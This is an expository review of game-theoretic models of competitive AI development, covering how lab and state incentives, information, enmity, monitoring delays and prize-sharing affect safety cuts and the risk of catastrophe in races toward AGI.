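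In Roussel and colleagues' model, countries either race or pause, and a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control. According to their formulas, if two countries are equally capable, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, both race when the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt, and above 8.9 both pause. If the loser still gets 30 percent of the prize after a safe win, the lower threshold falls to 0.8. These thresholds are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, because the 15 percent is a rough figure drawn from surveys of researchers.

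### How likely a loss of control is

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, that the winner of a race to superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that this assumption makes the race a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. An advantage large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence would have to come from a very rapid leap in capability, when AI would be hardest to control and a rival would have the strongest reason to attack before the project was finished. Even a controlled superintelligence could give the few people in charge of it enough power to end democracy at home.

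Their text describes a game in which R is 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0. The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint best whatever the rival does, so neither side would need to trust the other. This error doesn't affect the argument, which depends on the prize and the danger growing together. Abraham, Kavner and Moon treat them as independent.

Whether a country gains by racing while others hold back depends on both the chance of losing control and how bad that would be. Suppose that under mutual restraint nobody builds superintelligence, and that this outcome is worth 0. A country that races alone will certainly be first. It gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it doesn't, and its chance of losing control is p. Racing alone is then worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when p is above W/(W + D). That threshold is 20 percent if catastrophe is four times as bad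 as victory is good, and 5 percent if it is nineteen times as bad. Two people who agree on p can therefore disagree about which game the countries are in, because they disagree about how bad catastrophe is relative to victory.

Supporters of racing sometimes reply that a lead makes disaster less likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to slow down and work on safety. If he is right, p is lower for a country that is well ahead. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack first, and that a government intent on dominance might not use its lead for safety.

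*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which companies deploy AGI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. Because a catastrophe would harm every company equally, the harm cancels out when a company compares moving first with moving second. This is compatible with models in which enough danger creates a stag hunt, because the harm cancels only if a rival will deploy anyway, when holding back wouldn't prevent the catastrophe. If the rival would also hold back, restraint avoids the catastrophe, so the harm still counts in the decision. One would therefore expect a suicide region when no company believes that they can all hold back.

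### How bad a rival's win would be

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one. The United States considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, so it builds. It would hold back if it thought domination only a third as bad and China were certain to dominate rather than lose control of its superintelligence. It would also hold back if an agreement cut the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, even if it still thought domination as bad as extinction.

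Officials may not think domination is the lesser evil. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which suggests governments might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. According to Katzke and Futerman, the physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of the atomic bomb, thinking it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

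A milder defeat can make racing less tempting or more tempting, depending on what restraint means. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model, it makes racing less tempting, because a higher B makes the prize for being first smaller. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), whose own model treats defeat and catastrophe as equally bad, notes that a milder defeat could make breaking an agreement more tempting, because losing the race would be less bad. If cautious countries still build AGI, only more slowly, one of them will come second anyway, so a higher B makes restraint more attractive too. If restraint means that nobody builds AGI, only a country that races can lose the race, so a milder defeat makes racing more attractive.

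### Why behaviour doesn't settle it

Companies and governments look as if they are racing, but this doesn't show which game they are in, because both sides going fast is an equilibrium of the stag hunt as well as of the prisoner's dilemma. People can race even when racing is not in their interest. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), a post on the AI Impacts blog, compares companies and governments to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. An earlier article by Grace in Time listed facts that could change the game, such as how much safety a slower pace adds, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger rises if more parties speed up.

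It isn't clear that both sides are racing. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, though they warned that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would need no persuading, because racing would be its best choice whatever the United States did. But a country can also hold back because it lacks the means to go faster, so this is only weak evidence against a prisoner's dilemma.

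### Assurance or enforcement

Which game AI creates matters because the two games call for different remedies. Before AI, each lab in the two-lab game is willing to be careful if it is confident that the other will be. Trustworthy inspections could provide that assurance without any penalties. After AI, if lab A learned from an inspection that lab B was being careful, it would learn only that it could get 4 instead of 3 by not being careful itself.

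A prisoner's dilemma therefore needs enforcement, which changes the payoffs. A fine of 1.5 for being fast would lower T from 4 to 2.5 and P from 2 to 0.5. Being careful would then be better against a careful rival, but being fast would still be better against a fast one. The game would become a stag hunt, and each lab would still need assurance that the other would be careful. A fine of more than 2 would make being careful the better choice whatever the rival did. Inspections would still be necessary, because nobody can fine a lab without knowing that it was fast.

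Sharing the prize can change the game without punishing anyone. In the earlier example from Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model, with c at 1, suppose the winner has to give the loser 2.5. The winner now gets 7.5 and the loser gets 4.5, so speed is worth only 0.75. That is less than c, so the game becomes a stag hunt. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly finds that sharing enough of the prize closes the suicide region.

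Enforcement is much harder between rival states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions but admit that few concrete proposals are strong enough for the stakes. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state believes its survival is at risk, so they rely mainly on verification. Inspectors may learn military secrets, but Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence projects, which should be easy to distinguish from ordinary civilian AI. Verification alone won't stop the race if it is in fact a prisoner's dilemma.

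In chicken, openness can even backfire. If a lab shows that it has already committed to being fast, its rival gets 1 by being careful and −10 by being fast, so the rival's best response is to be careful. Each lab therefore has a reason to commit first, and if both commit before seeing the other's commitment, they get the disaster.

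## One-shot races that trade safety for speed

A real lab can cut its safety work by a tenth or by a half, and the danger depends on how much it cuts. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in a journal in 2016, models safety as a matter of degree. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once how careful to be, without seeing the others' decisions.

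### How far each team cuts

Each of n teams has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the teams' *enmity*. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution can make up for an ability gap of only a tenth of the full range. If μ is 0.5, a team without precautions beats any fully safe rival, however able that rival is.

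Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position, since researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. The teams are then alike, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε.

- The cut changes the winner only if the best rival was ahead by less than ε, which has probability ε/μ however many rivals there are. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally safe rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es. The expected gain is therefore εes/μ.
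- The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

A team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain from doing so equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams (n = 2), enmity e = 1 and μ = 1.5, each team chooses s = 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25 percent.

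Two such teams would get there from complete safety because each can gain by cutting safety slightly. Against a fully safe rival, a team's best choice is about 0.90, which raises its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.51. The best reply to 0.90 is 0.84, the best reply to that is 0.81, and the replies approach 0.75. Going straight from 1 to 0.75 against a fully safe rival would have lowered the team's payoff from 0.50 to 0.49. If 1 and 0.75 were the only options, the game would be a stag hunt and two fully safe teams could stay that way.

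### When teams know how capable they are

If each team knows only its own capability, its equilibrium safety is c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With the same numbers as before, that is half its capability. A weak team cuts safety deeply because it rarely wins, and so seldom bears the extra danger. Stronger teams have to allow for this, so even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, chooses a safety of 0.75, the level every team chose when no team knew any team's capability. The winner's average capability is 1, so its average safety is 0.5, and the risk doubles to 50 percent.

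If every team knows every team's capability, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. The average lead is 0.5, but a lead above 1 adds no further safety, so average safety is slightly lower than 0.5 and the risk is about 52 percent.

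The formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 1.5:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information can be a hazard. In their model, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, not even their own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know one another's capabilities as well as their own, rather than only their own, depends on how much they mind losing, as the middle row shows.

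The outcome of a race can also depend on luck. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes victory partly random. Their 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets the odds of winning at exp(m × lead), where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues'.

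For two teams with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when m, which measures how decisive a lead is, exceeds about 6. In less decisive races, private information is more dangerous. Public information leads teams to cut corners when they are close together but take fewer risks when they are far apart, and the in second effect increasingly dominates as luck matters more. Teams that know only their own capability keep taking risks even when the race is lopsided. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as having either kind of information. Whether teams should keep their capabilities secret from rivals therefore depends on how reliably a small lead wins, which is hard to measure in advance.

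### Whether the teams are trapped

When nobody knows any capability, each team's expected payoff is

s × [1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n].

The part in brackets is each team's expected payoff if all were fully safe. In the first example it is 0.5, and the equilibrium gives each team three quarters of that, 0.375. All the teams cut safety by the same amount, so the most capable one still wins and only the danger increases. This makes the equilibrium Pareto-inferior to full safety.

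The same is true when each team knows only its own capability. A team with a capability of 1 beats its rival two times in three, but when it wins, its AI works only half the time. The team's expected payoff is therefore 1/3, compared with 2/3 if both teams were fully safe.

With public information, however, the loss of safety may hurt only the leader. Suppose the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.8, and enmity is 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and expects a payoff of 0.4, when it could have had 1 if both teams had been completely safe. The other team gets nothing either way. Complete safety is better for one team and worse for neither, so the equilibrium is still Pareto-inferior, but the laggard has no reason to support a rule that would ensure complete safety. At an enmity between 0.4 and 1, the laggard would gain too, and at 0.4 or less the leader is already completely safe. If enmity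 were above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues left aside, the laggard would prefer a disaster to the leader's success, and the game would not meet the condition that no player wants the harm.

The timing of an agreement matters for the same reason. Before the capabilities became known, each team could expect about 0.24 from the race and 0.5 from a binding agreement on complete safety, so both would have signed.

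### More competitors

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 25 to 70 percent. A small cut in safety benefits a team as much as before, but the team is now less likely to win and so less likely to cause a disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot, adding teams can instead reduce the risk. With enmity at 0.5 and μ, the importance of capability, at 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

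These results depend on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, the race becomes more dangerous. By their formula, if the two teams' precautions count equally, the risk in the first example rises from 25 to 62.5 percent. A team with enmity of 1 cares about safety only if it wins, and half of that safety now depends on its rival's precautions, so its own precautions benefit it half as much.

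Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that the most reckless player determines the danger to everyone. Each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its own technology. Looser restrictions make the player stronger in the contest for a prize, but if anyone crosses an unknown threshold, a catastrophe strikes all of them. In this model, two players are the worst case, as long as nobody values winning more than avoiding catastrophe.

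Suppose each player loses 1 in a catastrophe and gains only 0.1 by winning, and a small edge in strength is nearly decisive (Polborn raises strength to the power of 30). If the danger rises in proportion to looseness, the formula for the least dangerous equilibrium gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two players and 32 percent with five. With more rivals, loosening slightly is less likely to make a player win, but the harm to a player from its own catastrophe hardly changes. As Polborn puts it, "Dead is dead," however many others die. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a team that cuts its precautions and then loses endangers nobody.

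A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a more familiar conclusion from different assumptions in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed, which raises the risk that AGI brings disaster once it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, much as in the "suicide region" described earlier.

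In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the danger depends on which side of the same critical number the number of firms falls. With few firms, more resources can make development safer because each firm can pursue both speed and precautions, according to an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work. Limiting computing power, which is often proposed as a safety measure, could therefore increase the danger in a market with few firms.

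None of these papers shows that competition in general is dangerous or safe. A regulator deciding whether to let two labs merge would need to know whether a losing lab's AI can still do serious harm and whether the merged lab would have the resources of both.

### When safety helps a firm compete

In all these races, safety lowers a competitor's chance of winning. If it didn't, a team in Armstrong and colleagues' model would choose complete safety regardless of its enmity toward the other teams. But safety can be an advantage if customers or courts punish unsafe products.

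*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancellations, the agency loses money. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for further safety training, which reduces such accidents and lowers the agencies' costs.

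Competition generally leads the agencies to invest *more* in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because an agency with lower costs takes customers from its rivals and ignores their loss. For two agencies whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a small reduction in one agency's costs raises its own profit by a third more than it raises their combined profit. As in a price war, the agencies could raise their combined profit by competing less, but they would do so by investing less in safety.

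The supplier may still invest too little in safety, because it has to bargain over its fees and gets only part of the benefit. As more agencies enter the market, each sells less and so invests less in safety, while the supplier invests more because its work benefits all of them. Total safety investment can therefore fall as a small market gains agencies, then rise once there are many.

Tsoy's result doesn't refute the race models, because it leaves out the conditions that produce a race. It covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes, and assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful and that no firm gains enough of an advantage from AI to drive out its rivals. A lab may therefore have good commercial reasons to stop its chatbot from insulting customers, yet still skimp on tests for dangers that no customer will notice before the harm is done.

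### How large the prize is

Enmity also measures the prize for being first. In the first example, any enmity of 0.75 or less would bring complete safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows how an agreement could lower enmity. The winner would give a fixed share of its profits to good causes that all the teams value to some extent. If the teams regard giving away all the profits as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, a pledge of about 36 percent is enough to make both fully safe. With a pledge of half, each team has an expected payoff of 0.55, compared with 0.375 in the original race, so both would want to sign. The agreement may be hard to enforce, though, because a team that builds transformative AI might be powerful enough to ignore it.

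Gan tries to measure how much of the labs' haste comes from competing for a prize. In the main scenario, three racing labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 percent. The labs also hurry because each bears only some of the danger it creates. Removing the competition before this second motive closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the competition accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

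These percentages are less informative than they look. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest to make that their best choice. The other motives were far too weak to explain that choice, so the contest had to account for the rest.

The practical value of being first is as uncertain here as in the two-lab game. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point to user data, which improves the leader's product, and to AI that speeds up its maker's own research. But an article in Lawfare argues that AI products have few of the network effects that keep customers with a market leader.

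Choi and colleagues also find that rivalry can make firms too slow to deploy. In their model, two firms each choose whether to deploy a possibly unsafe technology now or later, and can withdraw it if it proves dangerous. A large first-mover advantage can lead both to deploy too early. But if their technologies are similar and laboratory tests are poor, each may wait to learn from the other's deployment whether the technology is safe, even when deploying now would raise their joint profit. Waiting to learn from a rival only works if the first failure is reversible.

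### What a single choice leaves out

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time. If one of the two teams in the first example could publicly commit to complete safety before the other chose, the rival's best reply would be a safety level of about 0.90. The careful team would then win 44 percent of the time and have an expected payoff of 0.44, compared with 0.375 when both choose together. Its rival's expected payoff would be 0.51, and the risk of disaster would fall from 25 to about 5 percent.

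In the two-lab game after AI, a lab that bound itself to be careful would get 0, because its rival would still be fast. In the sliding-scale race, by contrast, the rival benefits from becoming safer when the first team does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that a credible commitment by one firm can slow its competitors and leave all of them better off. Rivals also slow down in Gan's model when one lab does, but only part of the way, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all labs.

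This works only if the rival sees the commitment and believes it. A lab that merely announces complete safety can do better by secretly cutting its safety level to 0.84 once its rival has settled on 0.90. In a race decided by one choice, the rival cannot respond, whereas labs that race repeatedly can make their future restraint depend on each other's past conduct.

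## Races over time and when restraint can hold

Suppose the labs in the two-lab game play it every year, and each sees what the other did. Each might be careful until the other lab is fast, then be fast every year after that. Game theorists call this strategy a *grim trigger*. With the payoffs after AI, the first lab to be fast gets 4 instead of 3 that year, but 2 instead of 3 in every later year.

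Whether going fast is worth it depends on how much the lab cares about later years. If it values each year's payoff at a fraction δ of the previous year's, going fast gains it 1 now and loses it δ/(1 − δ) later. The loss is at least as large as the gain when δ is 0.5 or more, so restraint can hold. δ also has to reflect the chance that the race will end. A lab that discounts the future by 10 percent a year and sees a 30 percent chance each year that the race will end has a δ of 0.63, which is high enough for restraint. If that chance is 50 percent, δ is 0.45 and restraint fails. Restraint also fails if both labs know which year will be the last. Both will be fast in that year whatever happened before, so neither can keep the other careful the year before by threatening to go fast later. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier year.

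Slow detection also weakens the threat. If δ is 0.9, careful labs can tolerate a six-year delay before they notice and answer a breach, but not a seven-year delay.

Even when restraint can hold, it is still an equilibrium for both labs to be fast every year. Repetition makes the prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, in which each lab needs to trust that the other will start out careful. But real labs don't play the same game every year, because a lab that gets ahead stays ahead for a while and the danger grows with what the labs have already built.

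### Keeping pace with safety

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose capabilities build up over time. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). There is no danger while both firms are at or below a threshold, which safety research raises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. Once either firm passes the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. Two firms that start at the threshold can race, or they can pace by moving at speed g to stay on it.

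A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's capability grows faster by 1 − g, so profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). The firms prefer this to pacing if the extra growth exceeds the hazard, the rate at which disasters strike.

A firm that is already ahead of a rival determined to race faces a different choice. If it slows to g, it gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. The rival's progress harms it either way, so β doesn't affect the choice. The firm therefore prefers to race unless the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

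These are the two cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem. The theorem covers equilibria in which firms respond only to the current capabilities and threshold. Because the hazard may rise as firms move further beyond the threshold, the theorem uses an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as under the actual hazard.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and pacing forever is not.
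- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, including both ends, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is a decade, a firm that races raises its own profit by about 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent, and the cutoffs are hazards of about 5 and 10 percent a year. Suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold and the discount rate r is 3 per decade. Each firm's expected profits, in years of profit at the starting level, are then:

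| Hazard | Equilibria | If both race | If both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | Racing only | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 7.5% a year | Racing and pacing | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 12% a year | Pacing only | 3.1 | 4.0 |

If racing carries a 3 percent risk of disaster each year, two firms that race forever are certain to cause one eventually, with a 45 percent chance that it comes within 20 years. They still prefer racing because most of the profits they care about come sooner. Racing is therefore not Pareto-inferior to joint pacing for the firms, so they are not trapped, even if a disaster would ruin millions of other people. The same is true of the labs that get 4 each while the public loses 5.

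Some other arrangement might still be better for both firms. Fudenberg and Koh rule this out only for firms that discount the future heavily, which with these numbers means r plus the effective hazard is more than 5. Racing then gives the largest total profit of any outcome. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a disaster costs the firms only their profits. If the firms also cared about outsiders' losses, pacing would be easier to sustain.

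At 7.5 percent a year, racing leaves each firm with about a tenth less than it could have, and neither firm can escape this trap by slowing down alone. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples keeps the same α, β, g and r but uses a hazard that rises with distance. In it, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The leader gets 3.40 years of profit if it paces until the rival catches up and then races again, and 3.45 if it races from the start. Pacing would be better if the rival were also willing to pace once it had caught up.

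The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other's profits. The greater this harm, the lower the hazard at which both firms would prefer to pace. The harm doesn't affect the upper cutoff, because a leader can't stop its rival from racing. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs by reducing the growth that pacing gives up. At g = 0.8, the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.4.

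### How firms keep each other in line

Firms can sustain the pacing equilibrium without keeping track of who abandoned restraint. A firm that falls behind races until it catches up, and the leader, knowing this, may do best to slow down and wait. Two firms that are level and slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up.

This works only if the firms haven't gone too far past the threshold. While they pause, they give up growth and still face the hazard from the systems they have already built. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, two evenly matched firms facing a hazard of 7.5 percent a year would pause if safety research needed less than about ten months to catch up, and race if it needed longer. An industry could therefore lose its chance to pace by starting too late, even if both firms would have paced from the threshold.

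The firms could also use a grim trigger, racing forever after any breach. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this sustains pacing exactly when each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing. Patience matters less directly here than in the yearly game because a rival responds at once, so a firm that cheats doesn't get a first year of easy gains.

Pacing isn't always the firms' best option. For the middle region, when r plus the hazard is below α, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development. Both earn more than they would by pacing, although pacing is safer.

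### Hidden progress and slow monitoring

AI companies often use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that a new capability becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and danger, only after a fixed delay. A firm that races in secret for two years while its rival works at half speed gains a lead worth one year of full-speed work. The rival can then respond by racing, but it can't undo the lead.

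In the middle region, pacing can hold only if the delay is short enough. With the same numbers as before, the longest delay that works is about 0.9 years at a hazard of 6 percent a year, 2.7 years at 7.5 percent and 6.1 years at 9 percent. From 10 percent upward, pacing can hold with any delay, because a firm would rather pace than race even if nobody were watching. Below 5 percent, no amount of openness is enough. A firm that wants joint pacing can therefore benefit from letting outsiders see its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing evaluators inside the company, such as staff from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

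*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in a race, each of which can stop only once and permanently. Developing new technology creates the danger, so the danger ends when both firms stop. In the main example, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, and racing until disaster is worth about 1.2. If each firm learns immediately when the other stops, both stop immediately in every equilibrium. If that news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, racing until disaster is also an equilibrium, because a firm that stops loses ground for too long before its rival follows.

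Fifteen units is a generous limit when disaster strikes after one unit on average. In general, restraint requires news to arrive at a rate above rα/(λ − α + β), where λ is the hazard. A higher hazard lowers this threshold, while greater impatience and larger gains from development raise it. Even above the threshold, each firm would rather stop second, so the firms may keep racing for a while, though not for long if news arrives quickly.

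Faster monitoring can also undo restraint when trust is low. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, and expects an irrational rival never to stop. Both may still agree to stop on a set date if news of whether the other has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If the news arrives faster, each firm does better to keep racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped, so neither stops. Restraint becomes possible again once the average delay is below about 0.6, because stopping first and waiting for the rival to notice is then worth the risk.

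In the one-shot race studied by Emery-Xu and colleagues, information about capabilities could also raise or lower the risk, but for a different reason. In that race, states learn how strong a rival is before making a single choice, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn whether a rival is keeping its word and can still change their behavior.

*AI Breakout Time*, a LessWrong post, proposes setting the limit on AI development well below the dangerous level, so that inspectors have time to catch a violator before it gets there. The post compares this with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a violator could go unnoticed for six months, the limit would have to be more than six months of full-speed progress below the dangerous level. Everyone who complies would then give up the safe progress in between. A War on the Rocks article on verifying limits on AI chips also asks whether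 detection would come soon enough to be useful, and warns that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". Firms below Fudenberg and Koh's lower cutoff have no such interest.

### Deploying first

The preemption game in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which David Tan released in December 2025, begins when a race is already under way. Each of two states can deploy AGI at a cost of I. The AGI is worth V if it works, which has probability π, and costs *each* state D if it fails. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

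- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the state that deploys first;
- −(1 − π)D for the other state.

Because the loss from disaster is the same in both lines, a state prefers to go first whenever V is above I/π, however terrible the disaster. But deploying is worth more than nothing only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/π. The "suicide region" described earlier is the range between these two values.

If I is 1, π is a half and D is 10, the region runs from V = 2 to V = 12. At V = 6, the state that deploys first expects to lose 3 and the other 5, so each wants to go first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. Doubling D to 20 raises the region's upper end to 22 and leaves its lower end at 2.

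A greater hazard helps the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back, but it doesn't restrain the states in Tan's, because Tan takes it as given that the rival will rush. Tan also holds π fixed at the moment of decision. More time for safety research would raise π for both states, but the comparison leaves out that benefit because it covers only going first now and going second now.

Good intentions can make the race worse. A state that believes its own AGI is safer than its rival's has an extra incentive to go first, equal to D, the harm from a disaster, times the difference in the chance of success. If it puts its own chance at 60 percent and its rival's at 50, the extra incentive is 1 when D is 10, and 10 when D is 100. The more such a state fears a disaster, the sooner it deploys, and both states can think this way at once.

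Tan expects inspections to calm the race while the states are far from AGI, because a leader that knows its rival is years behind can take its time. Near the end, inspections might have the opposite effect, because a laggard that learns it is about to lose everything may deploy an untested system. Tan would therefore combine inspections with a promise to share the prize. In the example with D at 10, the loser would have to receive about 45 percent of the prize to close the suicide region.

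### Waiting until the technology is safe

States may hold back without a threat or agreement if waiting makes the technology safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain technical knowledge at random. In each period, each state can deploy what it has or wait. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology always works and is completely safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, the enmity between the states, which is less than 1.

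If two states are level and both plan to wait, each has an even chance of losing the race, so each has an expected loss of e/2, where e is enmity. Suppose one state could instead deploy now and end the race with probability q, which includes a probability d of ending it in disaster. Deploying would avoid an expected loss of qe/2 but add an expected loss of d, so waiting is best if d is at least qe/2. With an enmity of 0.6 and a one-in-four chance of ending the race, the states wait if the risk of disaster is 7.5 percent or more.

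Whether a close race is safer than a lopsided one depends on the level of enmity and on how good the trailing state's technology is. A state that has fallen behind is more likely to lose, so it has less reason to wait. If enmity is high and its technology gives it a real chance of winning, it may gamble, and the danger falls if it catches up. If enmity is moderate or its technology is weak, it holds back until it has caught up, and the danger then rises.

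Stafford and his co-authors also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent per attempt. Above about 20 percent, they can sustain an equilibrium in which neither deploys that version unless it has become completely safe. Research that cuts the risk from 21 to 16 percent may lead them to deploy it. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react the same way. If the hazard above the threshold falls from 7.5 to 4 percent a year, pacing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms that had faced no danger begin to race. Research that raises the threshold faster has the opposite effect.

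*The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a bargain that might keep a laggard from gambling. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact is sometimes self-enforcing, because each side would lose something by breaking it.

### How much haste comes from competition

In the race that Gan models, a month of ordinary safety research reduces the danger of every later stage of development by about 8 percent. But delay also adds risk, because the labs spend longer with systems that are already dangerous. Slower development is still safer overall in Gan's main scenario, where development takes 18 months if three labs race and would take 69 months under a common rule.

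The rule would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 6 percent if the labs kept 5 percent of their computing power for safety research. The risk would fall to 4.1 percent only if every lab also raised that share to 25 percent. Raising the share without the rule would reduce the risk to 54 percent. By Gan's payoff formula, each lab can expect more than three times as much under the main scenario's common rule as from racing, so the race is Pareto-inferior for the labs.

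The gap arises because a racing lab requires a much larger safety gain to delay by a month. Gan measures this gain as a reduction in cumulative hazard, where 0.01 is about one percentage point of risk when the risk is small. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to justify another month, because it makes up for receiving profits later. A racing lab requires about 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 again makes up for later profits, 0.005 arises because the lab bears only a third of the hazard it creates, and 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

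The motives reinforce each other, so these parts don't simply add up to the 69-point gap in risk. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which closes over 90 percent of the gap. If Gan instead first makes each lab count all the hazard from its own research, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

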